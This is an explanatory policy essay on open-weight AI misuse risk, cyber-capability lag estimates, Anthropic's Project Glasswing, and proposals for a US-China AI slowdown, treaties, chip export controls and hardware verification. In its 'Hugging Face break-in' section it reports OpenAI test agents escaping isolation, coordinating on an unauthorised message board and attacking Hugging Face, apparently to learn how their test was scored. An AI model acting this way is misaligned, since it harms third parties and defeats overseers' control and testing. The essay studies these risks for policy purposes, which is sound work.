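A law can make a company monitor a model that runs on the company's own servers. It can do much less once the company has published the model's weights, because anyone can then download a copy and run it elsewhere. This makes capable open-weight models the clearest example of a weakest link for misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm.

Customers can reach a closed model only through its developer, who can look for misuse, fix weak safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. People can share copies, run them where nobody is watching and remove the safeguards. A filter like Anthropic's doesn't help, because whoever runs the copy can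 choose not to run the filter.

One release also supplies every user in the world. For defenders this is a weakest-link problem, but for attackers it resembles a best-shot good, because they all need only one capable open model. What they can do depends on the best model available without working safeguards. Suppose a well-guarded closed model has a capability of 100, and two unguarded open models have capabilities of 80 and 40. The best model attackers can use is then the one at 80. Better safeguards on the closed model don't change that, and neither does more care by the developer of the weaker open model. The outcome therefore depends on the most capable of the careless developers, and a careless developer who is years behind hardly matters.

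In 2026, the strongest open models came from Chinese companies. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Not everyone who can download such a model can run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. But attackers can rent chips or wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

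### How far open models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag of open models by finding when a closed model on sale first reached their scores on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By this method, the lag falls with each strong open release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

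Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated open models' lag behind closed ones at 4.4 months in September. It fitted trend lines to METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete half of the time. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, according to the trend lines. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. That is doubtful, because Epoch AI's general estimates of the lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

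The lag in cybersecurity seems to be longer. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) estimated that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The estimate is based on a single index, which can hide particular strengths. For example, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a public test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

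Other estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. AISI put GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Its simulated networks had no active defenders. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

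All of these figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or the test's questions can end up in the training data. When Kimi K3 came out, thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind, roughly twice the 95 days that Raschka calculated. One reason was that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

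### A delay that repeats

A safeguard on a closed model therefore delays misuse of a given capability by roughly the lag between closed and open models. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January and an open model matches it in June. Even perfect safeguards on the closed model would only delay attackers' access to the skill from January to June, because they could then use the open model.

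The delay repeats with every new capability. As long as the lag persists and the safeguards hold, attackers work with models several months older than the ones trusted defenders use. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task a model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the lag is also 5.7 months, the defenders' models can complete tasks about twice as long as the attackers' models can.

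Leaks such as the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos shorten the delay. Closed developers may be able to lengthen it by preventing distillation, and governments by restricting chip exports. In September, three American security agencies publicised an allegation that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5. Mozilla called the claim "asserted, and unshown."

The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in the meantime. A few months can be enough to patch a browser, but probably not to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen and distribute it worldwide, so a temporary safeguard helps much less against biological weapons. Anthropic tried this approach in 2026 in cybersecurity, the favourable case.

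### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave Anthropic's partners early access to Claude Mythos so they could secure their software. Besides the large companies that launched the project, more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of the model, which had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

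Anthropic announced the project on 7 April. Around the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks on software by itself. Defenders therefore had a little under five months.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the project's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Infosecurity Magazine wrote in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4 percent of these flaws were fixed. The true share may be higher, since companies can repair their own products without adding an entry to Anthropic's ledger.

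Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a post describing a study that gives a better idea of what Mythos added. The study compared 13 large American firms in the project with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. By that comparison, the 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than they otherwise would have, or 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was only about 40 percent. The second comparison is probably fairer, because large firms resemble one another more. But Anthropic chose the participants, and firms that were already improving their security may have been more likely to get in.

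If the effect was the same every month, 36 extra disclosed flaws a month at each of 13 firms would have added up to about 2,200 in just under five months. With the smaller gain, the total would be about 700. Either is a substantial amount of security work, but small compared with all the software that attackers could target.

A delay helps less when defenders repair flaws slowly. If they remove 2 percent of the remaining flaws each month, they eliminate about 10 percent in five months, and a sixth month adds less than two percentage points. If they remove 20 percent a month, they eliminate 67 percent in five months. Extra staff to write and install repairs could therefore help more than another month of secrecy. Defenders can also start with the most dangerous flaws, so they may remove a larger share of the danger than of the flaws.

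A published fix can even help attackers for a while, because it gives them clues to the flaw and users remain exposed until they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. A project that publishes thousands of fixes therefore also gives attackers thousands of these clues.

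*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing in June that open models had already made it pointless to debate restrictions on Mythos. The restriction would remain useful for about two more months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, then probably the best open model for hacking, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

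### Small defenders, researchers and customers

Glasswing left out most of the people who maintain software. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument. A technology executive says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that while OpenAI's agents were breaking into its systems, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

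Open models are also cheaper. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks, and according to Mediafax, a DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved 81 percent at $17 to $46. For the price of one attempt with OpenAI's model, a small company could test its own network at least five times with DeepSeek's, and a criminal could attack somebody else's network as many times.

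Whether cheap tools help defenders more than attackers depends partly on who acts on what they find. An owner can examine a system before releasing it and has permission to change it, but must keep up with repairs everywhere, while an attacker may need only one neglected flaw. A well-staffed company should therefore gain more from open models than a hospital that rarely updates its computers.

Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models also benefit customers. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models. In June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide after Washington blocked foreign access to it, which made some businesses doubt American suppliers, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s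 Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Customers value open models because nobody else can switch off a copy they run themselves, but this also makes a dangerous release irreversible.

These benefits are real, but most don't require every skill of the newest model. A bank that wants cheaper code doesn't need a model that can build attacks on browsers. The argument for unrestricted release of frontier models therefore rests mainly on the needs of defenders who were left out of programmes like Glasswing, and closed developers could weaken that argument by admitting more of them.

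### From a working exploit to an attack

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become downloadable in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but without a sudden change in the danger. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little evidence of major harm.

A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, came next, followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. The quiet September is weak evidence of safety because attackers need time to adopt a new tool. Defenders may have found the flaws disclosed in October, and the disclosures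 don't show what GLM-5.3 contributed.

Lambert mainly argues that an exploit, a working way to use a flaw, is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploits work only if the victim visits a website that the attacker controls. Saxe agrees in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most cybercrime, but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI agents could help with many tasks at once.

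The disagreement is about how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose an attack has four stages that require equal effort. A model that makes one stage effortless saves the criminal 25 percent of the total effort, while a model that halves the effort at every stage saves 50 percent. Anthropic has documented hackers and spies using Claude across several stages of an attack. It could do so because it monitors Claude's use, but nobody has similar oversight of a model running on a criminal's own computers.

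According to Saxe in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to fix flaws in bulk and monitor networks. The evidence up to late 2026 fits an expensive period of extra attacks and hurried repairs better than a collapse. But it covers only a few months with an open model this capable, and we can infer little from it about stronger models or biology.

### Two weeks instead of five months

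Developers of open-weight models can delay publishing the weights as a precaution. Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their models that are best at hacking. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn some software makers, but far too little for the repairs that Glasswing's participants were still making after five months.

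Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those measures can protect the version on Z.ai's servers, but they are hard to enforce on downloaded copies. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. This protection can be harder to remove from a downloaded model than a refusal is, because the model never learned the dangerous skill. It should work best for narrow knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It is harder to apply to hacking, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Users can also train a downloaded model on the missing material, though that takes data and expertise. AISI says that no current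 approach guarantees safety but that a combination could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Z.ai chose to train GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Without this training, the model would probably have been less dangerous, but also less useful to the small defenders Z.ai says it wants to help. Z.ai alone would have borne this safety tax, and the public would have benefited only until another open developer released a similar model.

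### Who gains from the warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models, and both could lose customers to them. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that the two companies' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw a serious competitive threat. In July, Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4 percent of the revenue.

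Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" that American companies asked for slower development just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. She also believes the companies are genuinely worried about safety. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of the concerns are sincere, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

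AISI, CAISI, SaferAI and Epoch AI, which don't sell competing models, also found strong hacking skills or missing refusals in their tests of Z.ai's models. Anthropic's claim that Claude's safeguards are far stronger than GLM-5.3's deserves more caution, because it compares the company's own product with a rival's. Supporters of open models have interests too. Mozilla campaigns for such models, and Krikorian described its report as partly advocacy, although Mozilla's browser was the one GLM-5.3 learned to attack.

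The motive matters more when companies propose remedies. A rule requiring every developer to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, whether open or closed, would put some of the burden on OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on Chinese models would spare them that burden and remove some of their cheapest competitors from the American market, while criminals could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

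## Attempts at a slowdown that includes China

American law can require American developers to test their models or wait between model generations, but it has little power over developers in China. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a slowdown that would begin inside American companies and eventually include Chinese ones. By the end of November, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but neither had agreed to slow down.

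### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. The attack did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a forecast, and the incident shows only that agents can work together against a target nobody gave them. It doesn't show that competition was to blame, since a developer without rivals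 could also fail to isolate its agents.

His other reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

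### Amodei's plan

Amodei wants developers to continue training models but advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His plan has three steps.

Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check whether it keeps its promises. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and could see most of what the company's own risk team sees. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks this way. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work. Fudenberg and Koh thought this kind of access could help firms to pace.

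Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. American antitrust law may prevent this, because it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei wants an antitrust waiver.

The companies would also have to decide what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) mentions models' capabilities, the use of computing power, and how a company divides its resources between serving customers and developing new models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared capability thresholds. Developers can agree on a threshold without measuring how fast anyone is advancing. But a threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to measure capabilities, and someone has to run those tests on unreleased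 models.

The last step is coordination with China, in four stages. The right-hand column spells out what each stage would require in practice.

| Agreement with China | What each side would have to check |
|---|---|
| No AI help with biological weapons | That models refuse such requests or lack the knowledge |
| Tests before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks | That the developer tested the same model it released |
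| A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | How much AI speeds up research inside each developer |
| A full pause | That nobody anywhere is training a more capable model |

Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

While American companies slow down, Amodei also wants the United States to increase its lead through export controls on chips, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. He thinks these measures could widen the lead significantly over three to five years. American companies could then slow down for longer, and the two countries would have more time to negotiate. But the United States would be asking China to cooperate while openly trying to hold it back.

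### Support from rivals and refusal from governments

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the proposal within two days. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators.

Other frontier developers did not join, and Leicht argues that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk." That overstates the weakest-link problem. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 22.6 percent. If four of them eliminated their risk and the fifth changed nothing, the total would fall to 5 percent. Leicht would be right if the developers' failures overlapped completely, or if the fifth used the slowdown to race ahead.

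President Trump rejected efforts to make his administration slow AI down. On 14 September, he called them part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. A week later, he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026).

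A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-weight models. China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* notes that the newspaper also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone.

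In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) found that the official criticism was mostly about how Amodei described China, with little about slowing down. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had also said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered those statements, but the government did not respond to them. It did respond within days when Amodei combined a slowdown with export controls and a warning about the Chinese Communist Party.

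Many Chinese technologists and policy experts were sceptical of Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential advisers expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang relied on published commentary and conversations, so they can't tell how common these views are, and they stress that Chinese experts as a group are not embracing the idea. But evidence that both sides could verify an agreement might change a sceptic's mind, though it would not persuade a government that rejected any limit on principle.

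### A hotline, an accord and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is."

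The channel is meant for cases like the Hugging Face attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would need a quick way to assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The channel's usefulness depends largely on details the governments had not settled. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the line in each country. A hotline doesn't weaken either country's competitive position, which probably made it easy to agree on. It can limit the harm from an accident, but it doesn't make either side more careful.

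On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January.

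The accord therefore covers part of what Amodei wanted from evaluators but does not limit speed. All six companies signed, so none of them loses much ground to the others by complying, but Chinese developers did not sign.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Restricting only "major" actions would still allow many autonomous weapons. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about what the guardrails would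 be or when they would apply. Still, Trump had previously dismissed limits as a gift to China, and he was now willing to negotiate them.

### "If we slow, China wins"

The main argument against an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. It has three premises:

- The slowdown would last longer than the American lead.
- Chinese developers would not slow down as well.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk from racing.

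The first two premises depend on each other, because the American lead shrinks only by the difference between the two countries' delays. If Chinese developers delay half as long as American ones, each month of American delay shortens the lead by half a month. The table shows how long American developers could delay before losing the lead, assuming the two countries otherwise advance at the same pace.

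| American lead now | China doesn't slow down | China slows half as much | China slows three-quarters as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Estimates of the lead over China run from about three months to a year, depending on the method. If China didn't slow down at all, a delay of a few weeks would leave some of that lead, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it on almost any estimate.

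Chinese progress might also slow if American progress did. Business Standard reports an estimate that China has about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and that its developers partly make up for this by distilling American models. Sheehan compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water-skier, who slows down when the boat does. Chinese developers can't overtake American ones by copying alone, but once they have caught up, they can start doing more research of their own.

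If this is right, two of Amodei's policies work against each other. A crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese developers further behind, but it would also make their progress depend less on American models, so each month of American delay would shrink the American lead by more.

Chinese developers have their own reasons to keep going. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu expects AI to match his skills within a year. He says he continues because other companies would build the same models without him, and because he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Many American researchers could give the first reason too. Liu is describing the prisoner's dilemma from the Chinese side, and his distrust makes an American promise to slow down less persuasive.

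The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such a race between a leader and a laggard. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning and the harm from losing control: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's plan assumes that China would sprint, and tries to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. This suggests that showing Chinese officials evidence of dangerous behaviour could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls, although controls might still give Americans more time while China sprinted.

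That kind of persuasion seems possible. Singer thinks Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress argues that American officials should raise loss of control and the pace of development directly in the bilateral talks, even though nobody should expect a treaty soon.

Judging the remaining premise requires comparing the danger of a catastrophe with the danger of a Chinese lead. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an American slowdown would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 to 6 percent but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10 to 30 percent. Because the second change is five times as large as the first, the slowdown is worthwhile only if a Chinese lead is less than a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. If Chinese developers slowed down too, and the chance of a Chinese lead rose only to 15 percent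 for the same cut in catastrophe risk, the slowdown would be worthwhile if a Chinese lead was less than four-fifths as bad.

The case for racing is strongest when AI can build its own successors. A lead of a few months could then become too large to close, and if China held it, the Chinese government could use it for surveillance and military power. The slowdown might not make the world safer, because Chinese developers would reach the same dangerous capabilities, with weaker safeguards if GLM-5.3 is a guide. Nobody has a proven way to check whether those developers are keeping an agreement.

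Abiri replies that a country racing without safeguards also endangers itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not show how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors, it is unclear why the United States would still control it.

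There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian thinks much of the anxiety comes from Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If every lead seems too small, the argument for getting ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down.

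The argument is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, at least while China's response is so uncertain. It is much weaker against delays shorter than the lead, and it doesn't apply to a slowdown that China joins and both sides can verify.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

One capable country that stays out can undo a joint slowdown. A conditional treaty protects early signers by binding nobody until enough countries have signed.

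In the prisoner's dilemma with five developers, each earns 10 if all are careful and 0 if none are, and a developer that is careless while the other four are careful earns 12. If a treaty takes effect only when all five have signed, signing early is safe, and the last to decide chooses between 10 and 0. If the treaty takes effect with four members, the fifth can stay out and earn 12 at their expense.

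Requiring every country to sign removes that temptation but lets any one country block the treaty. The 1996 ban on all nuclear test explosions can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some still haven't. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the harmful chemicals, and it took effect in 1989.

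A similar rule for AI might count computing power instead of chemicals, but the treaty could then take effect without China. If China has a tenth as much computing power as the United States, the United States alone has 91 percent of the two countries' total, which is enough to meet a 90 percent threshold. It would be better to name the countries that must join.

Everyone can keep racing until the treaty takes effect. After that, a member that cheats secretly can still earn 12 instead of 10. Under the treaty, no country has to slow down first, but other measures have to prevent cheating and deal with countries that stay out.

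### Trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries an economic reason to join. Members stopped trading the harmful chemicals with non-members, and later stopped buying some products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A factory therefore couldn't escape the rules by moving to a country outside the treaty and selling to members. Each new member shrank the market for outsiders, and every country eventually joined.

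In the example, a penalty of slightly more than 2 would bring in the fifth developer, because staying out earns it only 2 more than joining. The gain from racing to build powerful AI may look far larger to a government. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump said at the signing that there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place." A government that believes this won't give up the race, even if racing means losing its export markets.

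Members lose trade when they penalize an outsider, and they may decide that the penalty hurts them too much to impose. The outsider can also retaliate. In November, China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip rules, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trade penalties are also harder to enforce on open-weight models than on physical goods, because customs officers can stop goods at the border but anyone can download a model.

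Trade penalties should therefore work less well against China than against smaller countries that might host someone else's data centres. The United States has already threatened similar penalties. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion of US chip controls could face import restrictions.

### Export controls on chips

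Export controls limit what a country outside a slowdown agreement can do, whether or not it consents. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the chips in other countries' data centres. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies from China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it starts renting them to such companies. Suppliers need records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia,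 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

Chip makers lose sales under these controls, and data centres have to investigate their customers. The controls also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, since Chinese officials treat them as proof that Americans use safety as an excuse for containment. Over time, the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Trump said on 20 November that if Americans don't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves."

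Companies could get around the new rule by hiding their owners or smuggling chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a company might also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be awkward for one large training run but could be enough for many smaller experiments. The rule may also not survive in court. The Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover renting computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

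### Few chip makers and many countries

Chip controls are possible because very few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to the designs of American companies, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the special memory these chips need.

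If the governments of these countries agreed on who may buy large numbers of chips, they could limit AI development in most of the world before other countries had signed anything. A government in Africa or South America that wanted to host an unrestricted developer would have nowhere to buy the chips. A first agreement therefore needs the supplier countries and China, which makes some chips itself, but not every other country. This makes AI a far easier case than smallpox, because any country could have kept the virus alive.

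Countries without chip makers may resent rules they had no part in writing. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a body with broader membership should decide which of the most dangerous systems to restrict, because the dangers fall on everyone. Control over chips could make a slowdown enforceable early on, but it wouldn't by itself make other countries accept the slowdown as fair.

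### Checking the hardware

Export controls keep chips away from outsiders, and hardware verification checks what members do with the chips they have. Under a method computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described in 2023, each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it is working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which permitted training run produced each snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales to prevent hidden stockpiles.

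Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a secret training run used 1 percent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a government could run a secret project on smuggled or domestic chips. It could also alter the software that stores the snapshots.

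Inspections also risk exposing trade and military secrets, and older chips may lack the necessary functions. China would have to trust monitoring features in American hardware, which it has little reason to do. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip the company sold in China.

The history of arms control suggests starting with what inspectors can see. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear test treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not those underground. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is much harder to check, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

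Even inside the data centre, inspectors would have to look beyond pretraining, because a treaty that counted only large pretraining runs would miss most of the training. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share for later stages of training would rise from 5 to 55 percent.

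### When training gets cheaper

All of these controls weaken as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Suppose training a model with a certain dangerous skill takes 100,000 chips today. If the number needed halves every year, about 750 chips will be enough in seven years, which is roughly the number that the new American rule lets a data centre rent to a Chinese company without a licence. Reaching that level would take about four and a half years if the number fell to a third every year, and just over two if it fell to a tenth. Far more countries could then host such a project, and inspectors would be looking for a much smaller share of the world's chips.

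Cheaper training also helps developers with many chips, so chip controls can still keep an outsider from reaching the frontier first. How long the controls remain useful depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from the most capable model, a chip shortage may hold an outsider back for as long as it lasts. If the danger comes from a fixed skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the supplier countries have only a few years before they need the agreement of many more governments.
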